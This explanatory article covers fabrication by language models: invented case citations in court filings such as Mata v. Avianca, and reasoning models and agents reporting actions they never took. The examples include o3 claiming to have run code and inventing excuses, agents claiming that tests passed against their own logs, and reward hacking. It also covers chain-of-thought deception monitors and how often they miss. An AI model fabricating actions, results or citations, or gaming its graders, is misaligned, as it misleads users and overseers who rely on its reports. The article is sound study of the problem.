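# Fabrication in language models, from invented court cases to actions never taken

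## What counts as fabrication, in a chat model and in an agent

Fabrication, in a language model, is specific content presented as fact that the model had no source for. Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar products, produce text by predicting it piece by piece. Since 2023, lawyers have filed briefs that relied on court decisions invented by a chatbot. The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca* in New York. Since 2025, researchers have also caught models describing work they never did, as when OpenAI's model o3 claimed to have run code on a laptop. People who study the two kinds of fabrication disagree on how they are connected. Some see the same plausible guessing in a new setting. Others think newer training methods have taught models to misreport their work, and still others mostly blame the software and scoring around the model.

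Fabrication of every kind is usually called hallucination, meaning false output stated with confidence. The term applies whether or not the model had the truth available, and much of the disagreement is about whether it did.

### How a model writes, and what training adds

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the model's output as a conditional probability, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), which is the chance of each possible next token given all the tokens so far. Software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the result. No step in this loop looks anything up. A legal citation follows a strict pattern (two parties, a volume, a court, a year), so a model can complete the pattern whether or not the case exists.

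The same paper illustrates the point with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, and then asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits just as well, because it never settled on one at the start. So even "I was thinking of a teapot" reports something that did not happen. The paper's remedy is a hidden monologue in which the program writes the object down, and many current models do produce similar text before they answer.

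Two stages of training shape the probabilities. In pretraining, developers run the model over billions or trillions of examples and adjust its internal weights to improve its predictions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Nobody labels the sentences true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that spelling mistakes fade as models grow because spelling follows rules, but a pet's birthday follows no rule, so a model can't learn it from patterns.

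Post-training comes next, and much of it uses reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. The grader can be a person, a program or another model. People often reward the answers they prefer, while a program can check whether an answer in mathematics or code is right. In either case, training improves the score, and a model can sometimes earn a high score in a way the designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a grader that reads only an agent's closing summary would give a high score to a cheerful summary regardless of what the agent had done.

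A chat model answers directly in conversation. Developers train a reasoning model by reinforcement learning to write out intermediate reasoning, its chain of thought, before it answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites OpenAI's o1 and o3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as the systems that showed this could work. The safety report compares the two kinds of model on a riddle about something dark in the morning that somebody grinds and then drowns. The model without reasoning answers "sugar cube", explaining that a white cube looks dark in coffee. The reasoning model considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on the coffee bean. The sugar-cube answer shows how readily a model gives reasons for a wrong answer.

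An agent is a model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until it gives a final report. A tool call is the model's structured request to a program, and the tool result is what the program sends back. The harness is the software that executes the calls, returns the results, and logs both. In *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a survey of agent failures, Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) stress that an agent has no direct access to the state of the world and acts on whatever picture it has built from its observations. Its final report can therefore misdescribe what the agent itself did, an error that a chat answer usually cannot contain.

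### One test run, line by line

Suppose a developer maintains a program that calculates filing deadlines for a law firm. The developer asks an agent to run the test suite (a set of small automatic checks) and report the results. The record of the run is four lines long.

| Line | Where it comes from | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | The developer | Run the test suite and tell me whether anything fails. |
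| 2. Tool call | The model; the harness executes it and logs it | run_tests, folder "deadlines" |
| 3. Tool result | The test program; the harness logs it | 48 tests run, 46 passed, 2 failed: test_weekend, test_leap_year |
| 4. Final report | The model | I ran the suite. 46 of 48 tests passed; test_weekend and test_leap_year failed. |

Any fabrication would appear in line 4, where the model tells the developer what happened. If lines 2 and 3 were missing and line 4 were unchanged, "I ran the suite" would be a fabricated action, a claim by the model that it did something it did not do. The figures would be a fabricated result, a value presented as a tool's output that no tool returned. If lines 2 and 3 were present but the model reported that all 48 tests passed, the action would be real but the result would still be fabricated.

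A fabricated citation is a reference to a case, quotation or holding (the point of law that a case decides) that does not exist. If the report went on to say that test_weekend fails because an appeal court changed how weekends are counted, and gave the parties' names, a year and a quotation for a ruling that no court had issued, somebody would have to search a law database to discover the fabrication, because the log doesn't show whether the ruling exists. The claims about the action and the result can be checked against lines 2 and 3 of the log, which are normally in the text the model is continuing when it writes line 4.

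A model can write a tool call that never runs, so the log has to record which calls were executed, not just which were written. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested thirteen agents on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. It counted a run as fabricated if no tool output had arrived and the answer still asserted an action or result that only a tool could supply. Refusals, empty answers and statements of intent did not count. Among the commercial models, 469 runs with a deliberately altered first call contained no executed tool call. In 462 of them, the model had written its request and its final answer in the same response, and the harness accepted the answer and stopped before running the request. The developer then receives, for example, a forecast that no weather tool produced.

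An agent may also test its code, edit it, and then report that the edited version works. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build other agents, compared final reports with the recorded steps and called a report unsupported only if the record contradicted it. Four of the six unsupported reports on newly built agents claimed that code worked or that the builder had verified it, when the code, or the part in question, had never run in its final form. Whether that is a fabricated action depends on how one reads "verified". According to *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), such cases are hard to classify partly because a report can combine several steps and refer to different versions of the same file.

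So the log makes it easy to check what an agent did, but deciding what it claimed takes judgement. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of coding agents, two separate implementations of the same rules found that the agent ran tests in 99.7% and 100% of requests. They found that the last test run passed and the agent then claimed success in 61.3% and 56.3%. Detecting a call to a test program is nearly mechanical, but deciding whether a paragraph claims success requires interpreting it, and some models write no closing paragraph at all.

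Researchers have not agreed on names either. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of office-software tasks, classifies several behaviors as hallucination. It has separate labels for claiming an action that is not in the trace, asserting invented values, claiming completion against the evidence, and describing a situation that does not exist.

### An error, a guess, and a statement against the evidence

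Grouping all fabrication under "hallucination" is best avoided. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) notes that the term has no consensus definition, so lies can be counted as a kind of hallucination or as something else. Lin and colleagues apply the term to an agent's reasoning, execution, perception, memory and communication. Used this broadly, it covers at least three situations that call for different responses.

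Sometimes the model is simply wrong. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model that names France as football World Cup champion because its training ended before Argentina won in 2022. The statement is false, but it came from a source that was correct at the time. Mistakes in working out an answer belong here too. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the paper behind OpenAI's article, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the chat model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and over ten trials it answered "2" or "3" when the correct answer is 1.

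Presenting a guess as knowledge is different. Kalai and colleagues asked the same model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; his birthday is in autumn. The model should have abstained, which means saying "I don't know" or "I could not do this" instead of answering. OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show how much abstaining can help. Its older model o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 26% wrong. They answered almost the same share correctly, 24% and 22% respectively, so nearly all the difference was in whether they guessed or abstained when they didn't know the answer.

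Shanahan and colleagues propose regenerating an answer many times to tell a guess from a learned error without looking inside the model. Made-up content varies between attempts, while a falsehood learned in training stays much the same. The birthday example fits this pattern. The test will miss some cases, because a model may favour one plausible guess so strongly that it repeats it every time.

In the remaining situation, the model contradicts evidence available to it, either in its training data or in the text in front of it. *AgentSWE* describes a builder running on Qwen3.6, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, that had received feedback that its web-research agent produced no matching citations. One round later, the builder reported that the agent was complete and that every citation resolved. Another builder, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reported that two tasks had stayed at zero in every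 round, although its own record listed scores of 36 and 22 on one of them. More information would not obviously have helped in either case, because the builders already had access to the evidence they contradicted.

Kinds of fabrication differ in how they relate to the evidence the model had. An invented court case looks like a guess presented as knowledge. A report of 48 passing tests, when the result a few lines earlier was 46, contradicts evidence in the model's context. An invented test run is harder to classify, because the context contains no statement that the test wasn't run, only the absence of a tool call. If that absence counts as evidence the model had, the invented test run is quite unlike the invented court case. Otherwise, the model filled a gap with something plausible both times.

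### Why "lie" is a disputed word

Most people would call the invented test run a lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) uses a definition of lying from philosophy, in which the speaker states something it believes to be false and intends the hearer to accept it as true. The benchmark determines a model's belief separately and compares it with what the model states under pressure, so a model can be wrong and still count as honest. *How to Catch an AI Liar* also requires that the speaker know the correct answer, and *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) uses the word only when the model knows the truth and has an incentive to say something else.

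All of these definitions require a belief, and most require an intention. Shanahan and colleagues argue that a chatbot literally has neither. On their account, it cannot assert a falsehood in good faith or set out to deceive, but it can make things up and play a character who believes or deceives. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises a related doubt about experiments that instruct a model to deceive. The model may treat the instruction as a role to play, like an actor who expects the audience to know the lines are fiction.

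That doubt is weaker for an agent that reports on its work to a developer who has not asked for fiction. Shanahan and colleagues also limit their argument to base models, which have only been pretrained, and say it is unclear how well the role-play account applies after reinforcement learning. All commercial reasoning models have undergone reinforcement learning. Halstead and Westover, who tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, grant that when a chat model claims to have finished a task it cannot do, nobody can easily tell whether it is hallucinating, trying to please, or deliberately deceiving. But they argue that a reasoning model's chain of thought frequently shows an explicit intention to deceive, for instance when someone demands that the model carry out a program's steps exactly as written and report the result. Their argument assumes that the chain of thought accurately records what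 produced the answer and that a written plan to mislead amounts to an intention.

A middle course is to define deception without referring to belief. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) calls output deceptive if it communicates the opposite of a truth available in the training data or context, and if acting on the falsehood would serve the model's instructions. That can at least be checked. Calling something a fabrication requires even less, since one can compare a report with a log, or look up a citation in a law library, without deciding what the program believes.

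### One failure class or two

A failure class is a group of failures that share a cause, so a remedy for one should work on the others. Similar failures can have different causes. A car with a flat battery and a car with an empty tank both fail to start, but jump leads help only the first. People call both an invented court case and an invented test run fabrication because both are specific, confident and false, but that resemblance is weak evidence that they share a cause.

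Three questions are more useful, and one is whether the model has the truth available when it fabricates. If a model invents a test run while the log in its context shows that none took place, a lack of knowledge explains little. Kalai and colleagues cite work finding that a model's internal activations carry signals about its own accuracy, so a model that fabricates a citation may also have some indication that it is wrong.

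Another question is whether training for reasoning changes the rate of fabrication. If invented citations and invented actions have a single cause, they should rise or fall together, and a training method that lowered one while raising the other would strongly suggest two causes. Comparing raw counts can mislead, because a chat model without tools has few occasions to claim that it used one, and the count of fabricated actions will rise with the number of occasions even if nothing else changes.

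The last question is whether the same remedies work on both kinds of fabrication, which follows from the definition of a failure class. A program that checks every citation against a database and every claimed test run against the log would catch both kinds whatever had produced them, so its success wouldn't show that they share a cause. The informative remedies act on the model before it writes, by changing what training rewards or what the model can look up.

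## Invented case law in court filings, 2023 to 2026

Courts keep the longest public record of fabrication by language models. A legal citation gives a volume and a page, so anyone with a law library can check within minutes whether a case exists. A judge who finds an invented one often explains in a written ruling how it got there. *Mata v. Avianca* is still the most instructive example, because one of the lawyers filed his exchanges with the chatbot as evidence.

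### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the case, saying he had sued after the two-year limit set by the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that Avianca's 2020 bankruptcy had paused that limit. US bankruptcy law halts most lawsuits against a bankrupt company, so the argument had some basis, but they needed rulings that supported it.

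Judge Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) describes how Steven Schwartz, a lawyer with about thirty years in practice, did the research for Mata. His firm worked mainly in New York's state courts, and its research service, Fastcase, gave him little access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine". He first told it to argue that the defendant's bankruptcy had paused the time limit, and it wrote a general answer that agreed with him and cited no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, wording his prompts as if such rulings existed. The chatbot, in Castel's words, "complied by making them up."

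Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief. LoDuca checked its style but read none of the cases it cited, and filed it on 1 March 2023. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of those cases. Castel also searched and could not find several of them. In April he ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine of the decisions.

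Schwartz found two of the nine opinions on Fastcase, failed to find one, and went back to ChatGPT for copies of the other six. It supplied what looked like partial versions, but no judge had written any of the six. LoDuca filed them on 25 April. Schwartz later described this in a sworn declaration, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing* quotes at length.

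Castel examined the three decisions that ChatGPT had attributed to federal courts. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* begins as a claim by Susan Varghese over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then becomes a complaint by an Anish Varghese whom the airline had refused to board on an overbooked flight out of Bangkok. He files for one kind of bankruptcy but is later described as being in another, and the text stops before reaching a conclusion. The story changes because ChatGPT, like the chatbot in the game of twenty questions, had no fixed version of the facts. *Petersen v. Iran Air* confuses the District of Columbia with the state of Washington and cites itself as precedent. *Miller v. United Airlines* concerns a real crash in 1991 but adds a United bankruptcy in 1992 that appears in no public record. It also lists Alberto R. Gonzales, the name of a former US attorney general, among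 the airline's lawyers.

The references were wrong in several ways. *Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.*, which the Varghese opinion cites, does not exist, and the volume and page given for it belong to *Gibbs v. Maxwell House*. *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* is a real Supreme Court decision from 1996, but ChatGPT gave it a different court and year and cited it as an authority on bankruptcy, which the real decision doesn't discuss. *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng* is real and ChatGPT cited it correctly, but the words ChatGPT quoted are not in the opinion, an error that someone checking only whether the case existed would have missed.

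### The claim to have double-checked

Schwartz's *Affidavit* (2023), which LoDuca filed on 25 May, was the first admission from Mata's side that ChatGPT had produced the cases. Schwartz attached phone screenshots in which he asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case. ChatGPT answered that it was, and he asked for its source. According to Willison's transcription in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* (2023), ChatGPT apologised for the confusion and said that "upon double-checking" it had found that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. Mondaq printed the same wording, but The New Republic rendered the reply as a claim to have double-checked the databases themselves.

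ChatGPT had not double-checked anything, and Willison pointed out that it couldn't. Its reply is therefore a fabricated action, produced by a chat model no later than May 2023, about two years before researchers reported the behaviour in reasoning models, so training for reasoning can't be the only cause. But this single exchange doesn't show how often chat models made such claims. The claim was also minor, a stock reassurance to a doubtful user, and the model had no tool it could have used instead. Willison guessed that the phrase came from the training data, because people who doubt an answer are so often told "yes, I double-checked".

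Castel wanted to know when Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real. Schwartz wrote in May that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content", which Castel said strongly suggested that he had asked before one of the two filings. In June Schwartz swore that he had asked only after 4 May, when Castel called the cases bogus and ordered LoDuca to explain, and that by then he strongly suspected the answer. Castel found the accounts contradictory and treated them as evidence of bad faith. If the June version is right, the false reassurance misled nobody, because LoDuca had already filed both the brief and the invented opinions.

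Willison at first found it hard to believe that ChatGPT had written the opinions without deliberate coaxing. On 27 May 2023 he tried to get it to expand the Varghese citation into a full case, but kept running into obvious warnings. He then found that asking for a complete summary of the case sometimes produced a realistic fake from ChatGPT 3.5. At other times the same prompt produced an apology that it "couldn't find any information or details about the case". This apology was also slightly misleading, since "couldn't find" implies a search.

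### The duty to read what one cites

Courts based the sanctions on the lawyers' own conduct. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a paper to the court certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its legal arguments or that there is a serious case for changing the law. Castel held that an invented opinion is not existing law. A lawyer who keeps relying on a paper after learning that it is wrong can also break the rule.

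When a judge starts the sanctions process on the court's own initiative, as Castel did, federal courts in New York also require subjective bad faith, a stricter standard than carelessness. Conscious avoidance can meet that standard. It means being aware of a high probability that something is false and avoiding confirming it. Schwartz had looked for Varghese, failed to find it, and said nothing. LoDuca had sworn to the April filing without any basis, and he had obtained extra time by saying he was on holiday when it was Schwartz who was away. Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented opinion.

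He wrote that there was nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool, and that the record would look quite different if the lawyers had come clean in March or April. A footnote describes how the invented cases spread to another brief. The lawyers whom Schwartz and his firm hired for the sanctions hearing listed three of the fakes as authorities in the first version of their own brief, then noticed the mistake and corrected it themselves.

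The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, said in *Park v. Kim* (2024) that lawyers must read and confirm the authorities they rely on. A lawyer who does so will discover any invented cases, so it matters much less whether the lawyer knew that chatbots invent them. The National Law Review (2026) describes how Judge Failla applied the rule two years later in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark suit in Manhattan federal court. She held that even if she believed everything the defendant's lawyer told her, he would have violated Rule 11 by submitting cases he had not read.

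In June 2025 that lawyer had filed a brief in which 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist. Failla ordered him to explain. His response, which appeared to be AI-generated, contained another false citation, and while the matter was pending he filed a proposed reply brief with another invented case. Under oath in August he said he had found cases through an internet search and then run the brief through three rounds of AI review. He had never checked the citations himself, although he admitted he could use legal research tools through a bar library. In February 2026 Failla struck his filings and entered a default judgment because of them, so his client lost the case. In October the court ordered him to pay $38,877.59 to the opposing attorney who had exposed the citations. The fees would have been about 10% higher if the sanctioned lawyer had not practised alone and had limited means.

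By this account, the three rounds of review either missed the 14 invented cases or introduced some of them. A model can confirm that a case exists only by looking it up. If it just rereads the brief, an invented citation in the correct format will not look wrong.

A Louisiana lawyer drafted a motion with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in the first draft, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), an AFP report. The lawyer asked Claude to correct the errors and filed the result without reviewing it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. found seven quotations that misrepresented the rulings the lawyer cited or did not appear in them. On 18 May 2026 the judge fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, writing that "ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse", but granted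 part of the motion. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who tracks these cases, told AFP that some lawyers still win despite the inventions because they were right on the merits.

People also claim to have made checks that they never made. In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, another case in the Manhattan court, Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein ordered the plaintiff's lawyer to explain fully how she had drafted two briefs with invented citations. The lawyer described her usual process, which included checking case names, docket numbers and citations by hand against the primary sources. Gorenstein called the suggestion that she had done so here "obviously false", because a manual check of any of the fabricated citations would have exposed it instantly. She blamed typographical errors and later suggested that LexisNexis's AI features might have generated the citations. He found no evidence for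 either explanation and fined her $2,500. He also held it against her that she had filed more false citations after his first order, including two in an appeal brief. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* quotes his ruling.

Gorenstein had no log of what the lawyer had done, so he inferred from the state of the citations that the lawyer had not checked them. This inference works when a check would certainly have caught the error. Readers can infer the same when an AI agent claims to have verified something but the result is plainly broken, and with an agent they can normally check a log as well.

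Penalties have grown since *Mata*. In April 2025 Lee Dunst, a magistrate judge in New York, put the usual range at $1,500 to $5,000. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports a $15,500 fine in Oregon that December and an order in Illinois that a law firm and one of its partners pay their opponents $59,500. In a Mississippi case in 2026, Judge Sharion Aycock sanctioned lawyers on both sides for citing cases that did not exist. She fined four of them $8,000 in total and barred two from her district for two years. Judges have made the same mistake, and Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, publicly criticized two of them over faulty rulings.

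### Counting the cases

In 2023 Willison hoped that the story of *Mata* would spread far enough to "inoculate" lawyers against repeating the mistake, but *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025) called that assumption naive. Eight days before the *Mata* ruling, a court had ruled on several fake citations in *Scott v. Federal National Mortgage Association*, where the plaintiff was self-represented (eDiscovery Today, 2025).

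The usual measure of the problem is Charlotin's public database of rulings. It held 149 cases on 8 June 2025 and 690 by 16 December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Bloomberg Government reported 712 cases at the end of that month and said courts had written about 90% of those decisions in 2025. By June 2026 the database held 1,600 cases from 35 countries, including 1,116 from the United States, 173 from Canada, 74 from Australia and 59 from Britain. On 12 October 2026, Vaquill AI (2026) found 2,184 cases on the database's page, including 1,492 from the United States.

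These figures cover only what courts have noticed and written down. Charlotin includes a ruling when the court has found or implied that somebody relied on hallucinated material, and with a few exceptions he leaves out allegations. He says he does not try to cover all fake citations or all use of AI in court. The list misses briefs with invented cases that nobody looks up, and those that a judge rejects without comment. Some disputes appear more than once. In late January 2026, two of the 50 latest entries concerned the same Maryland lawsuit.

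Those 50 entries cover two weeks of rulings and give a better idea of the material than the headline total. The person who relied on AI was a self-represented litigant in 30 of them, a lawyer in 18, a prosecutor in one and a judge in India in one. Only two entries identify the AI tool, and in most of the others Charlotin recorded the use of AI as implied. Many of the cases ended with a warning at most. In one Kansas case, the court had not established whether the brief contained any fabrications, but Charlotin's own citation checker found at least two.

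Nobody knows how many court filings people have drafted with AI, so the share that contain invented cases can't be calculated. If people drafted ten times as many filings with a chatbot as in the previous year, and the share with an invented case fell by half, the number of filings with invented cases would still rise fivefold. A steep rise in that number could therefore occur whether models invent cases less often than they used to or more often.

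Detection has changed too. eDiscovery Today doubted that better detection alone explains the rise, because it should also have turned up many cases from 2023 and 2024. The objection has some force, but greater vigilance would mostly turn up new cases, since judges and opposing lawyers look closely at the filings in front of them and few people have any reason to reread old ones. Lawyers also have a new reason to look, because courts now make offenders pay for the time opponents spend exposing invented citations. The National Law Review suggests that one such award, in *Flycatcher*, may have created a financial incentive for opponents to police AI-generated filings.

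The list also depends on how much one person can keep up with. In September 2025 Charlotin was adding two or three cases a day, and by December five or six. He told Bloomberg it was "really starting to feel a bit too much". Other people help by sending him cases, but coverage will tend to be best in the countries and courts they follow.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher whom Willison (2025) quotes, found that people without a lawyer accounted for most of the US cases in the database. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis by the company LawDistrict that put their share at 60%. Pfefferkorn pointed out that most people in the United States cannot afford a lawyer, so free or cheap AI tools are an obvious option. Part of the growth in the count may therefore come from people without lawyers now using chatbots to write court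 papers. These filers often have no subscription to a legal database and no training in how to check a case.

LawDistrict also sorted 3,609 errors by type and found that 53% were citations to cases that do not exist, 26% misrepresented real cases, and 20% were false quotations. All three types had appeared in the invented Varghese opinion. Gorenstein used a much narrower definition in *Jimenez-Fogarty*. He excluded citations that gave a wrong page or name for an otherwise relevant case, and even those that completely mischaracterised a real holding on the same topic. A court using his definition would count far fewer errors than LawDistrict in the same briefs.

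The number of new cases may have started to fall. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports a legal scholar's finding that the worldwide count fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. In the US, Legal Reader reported 574 cases in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025, and LawDistrict projected between 1,200 and 1,300 for the full year. Both the US figures and the worldwide decline can be accurate if the number peaked early in the year, in which case the projection is probably too high. The decline could mean that filers are checking more carefully or that judges have grown tired of writing about each instance, and late discoveries can still raise the count for a recent quarter.

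### Measured rates

Measuring how often a model invents cases requires giving it a fixed set of legal tasks and checking every citation, including those no judge would ever have seen. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes such a test. Researchers there gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of the models behind the free version of ChatGPT and checked the more than 8,000 resulting citations against Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database of court decisions.

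The early GPT-4o models did much better than the GPT-3.5 models before them, but GPT-5.1 had a hallucination rate of 6.57%, which the researchers describe as a statistically significant regression (p = 0.001). This is evidence against assuming that the cases in Charlotin's database come mostly from old models and that such cases will stop appearing as people upgrade. The test covers only free models and one kind of task, though, and OpenAI has released newer models since GPT-5.1.

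A 6.57% rate of invented citations can affect a much larger share of briefs, because each brief cites many cases. Eight models and 100 prompts make about 800 drafts, so the average draft contained roughly ten citations. If each citation had an independent 6.57% chance of being invented, about half of all ten-citation drafts would contain at least one invented case. A brief with 60 citations, like the one in *Flycatcher*, would contain about four. Real errors probably cluster, so fewer drafts would be affected, but each would contain more invented cases. The researchers add that newer models cite more cases per document and draw them from a broader and less familiar range, which takes longer to check. A newer model could therefore invent a smaller share of its citations than an older one and still make more work for a court.

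Legal research companies offer tools that use retrieval, meaning that the software first searches a collection of real legal documents and gives the model what it finds, so the model doesn't have to rely on its training alone. *Hallucination Free?* (2025), an article by Varun Magesh and colleagues in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*, found that such tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites this result and gives *United States v. Farris* (2026), a decision of the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, as an example of the problem reaching the courts.

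Those rates look worse than GPT-5.1's, but they come from a different test of different products, so they don't show that a lawyer would be safer with free ChatGPT. The number of court cases per product in Charlotin's data is also a poor guide to reliability, because far more people use ChatGPT than specialised legal tools and hardly any of the rulings identify the tool. AFP reported that his data suggested the specialised tools were more reliable than mainstream chatbots, although not immune to fabrication.

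Retrieval should have helped most in situations like Schwartz's, where the program had no case law to look at, but it doesn't remove the problem. The search can return the wrong documents or none, leaving the model to guess much as ChatGPT did in 2023. The model can also misstate a decision that the search did retrieve, an error that a lack of information doesn't explain.

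## Reasoning models and agents that report work they did not do

In 2023, ChatGPT assured Steven Schwartz in one short phrase that it had double-checked a court case. Two years later, testers found reasoning models describing in detail checks that had never happened, including the program they claimed to have used, its output, and why the evidence was no longer available.

### The prime number that o3 claimed to have tested

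Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 before its release in April 2025 and published its findings as *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025). It collected more than 1,000 conversations with the model. People wrote some of the prompts, and automated investigators, which are language models instructed to draw out a particular behaviour in conversation, wrote the rest. Transluce sorted the conversations with its own software, Docent, in which a language model reads the transcripts and groups those that show similar behaviour.

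The version of o3 in these tests had no tools and couldn't run code. But in 71 transcripts, it claimed to have run code on its own laptop, outside ChatGPT, and to have copied the results into its answer.

In one exchange, a user asked o3 for a random prime number, and o3 gave a number divisible by 3. When the user questioned the answer, o3 claimed to have overwhelming statistical evidence that the number was prime. When the user pressed further, o3 claimed to have tested it with SymPy, a Python mathematics library, and printed what it presented as the program's output, with timings.

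Faced with this, o3 still claimed that it had run a test. It said the original number was prime but had been corrupted, first blaming a typing mistake and then a clipboard problem. It said it could not supply the original because it had already closed the Python session.

The SymPy test is a fabricated action, and its printed output is a fabricated result. The excuses are also fabricated actions, each supporting the one before it. They are believable because people do make copying errors and close windows too early. Someone who didn't know that this version of o3 couldn't run code could have taken the story for an honest mistake, and the wrong number alone wouldn't have ruled that out.

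Transluce found that two earlier OpenAI reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, also claimed to have used tools they did not have, so the behaviour was not limited to one unfinished version. It proposed several causes, including training with tools that were missing in the tests. The count of 71 transcripts out of more than 1,000 is not an estimate of how often o3 did this for ordinary users, because the investigators were trying to provoke it and the version of o3 that OpenAI released in ChatGPT could run Python.

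### What OpenAI found in its own models' reasoning

OpenAI can read a model's full chain of thought, while ChatGPT users see only a summary. It first searched that text for deception in September 2024, when it released o1-preview, an early version of o1. For the *o1 System Card*, a developer's report on a model's tests and risks, OpenAI (2024) used GPT-4o as a monitor, a second language model that flags problems in a model's output. GPT-4o read o1-preview's chains of thought and answers and looked for cases in which the model had knowingly given a user wrong information or left out something crucial.

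The prompts were synthetic imitations of ChatGPT conversations. The monitor flagged 811 of 102,443 responses, or 0.79%. OpenAI counted 389 of these as intentional hallucinations, meaning that the answer was wrong and the chain of thought contained some evidence that the model knew it was wrong. Another 183 were wrong answers without such evidence, and 18 were overconfident. The other 221 were relatively harmless, such as answers cut off for length.

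Most of the intentional hallucinations came from requests for references to articles, websites or books, which o1-preview could not look up because it had no internet search. In OpenAI's example, a user who has been discussing brownie recipes asks for more references. The model writes in its chain of thought that it can't retrieve real web addresses and should format plausible ones. It then lists twelve sources that do not exist, with links and summaries.

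These are fabricated citations, as in *Mata*, but here the model had written, just before answering, that it could not look anything up. OpenAI did not have a separate category for false claims about actions, so its figures can't show whether o1-preview also invented test runs, as Transluce later found o1 doing.

They are also a poor measure of how much the monitor missed. OpenAI reported that the monitor was 92% accurate on a small internal set of deceptive and honest responses. If it had wrongly flagged 8% of the honest responses in the large sample, it would have raised about 8,000 false alarms, ten times its total number of flags. The small set was evidently much harder than ordinary conversation, so the monitor's accuracy on it is a poor guide to how many deceptive answers went unflagged among the 102,443.

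In August 2025, OpenAI used a broader definition of deception for GPT-5. It counted a response as deceptive if the response misrepresented the model's internal reasoning or the actions the model had taken. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI acknowledged that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions, said it had completed tasks when it hadn't, or invented past experiences, which confirmed the kind of behaviour Transluce had reported.

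To find out how common deception was, OpenAI ran a chain-of-thought monitor over a large set of conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3 and about 2.1% from a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI had trained to admit when it could not complete a task. On an internal test set, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive conversations.

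o3's true rate would be about 4.6% if those two figures held for real use, because false alarms and misses would nearly cancel. They may not hold, because the share of flags that are correct falls as deception gets rarer, and test sets for monitors usually contain far more deception than everyday traffic does. The 4.8% also combines serious cases with minor ones, including some responses that were only more confident than the reasoning behind them.

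Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported rates of deception in real traffic during a pre-release trial of GPT-5.2. The kinds of deception counted included lying about which tools the model had run or what they had returned, and claiming to work in the background when no work was going on. They also included fabricated facts and citations, overconfidence and reward hacking.

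| Model | Published | What the monitor read | Share of responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | Responses to synthetic prompts | 0.79% |
| o3 | August 2025 | Conversations representative of real use | about 4.8% |
| gpt-5-thinking (near-final) | August 2025 | Conversations representative of real use | about 2.1% |
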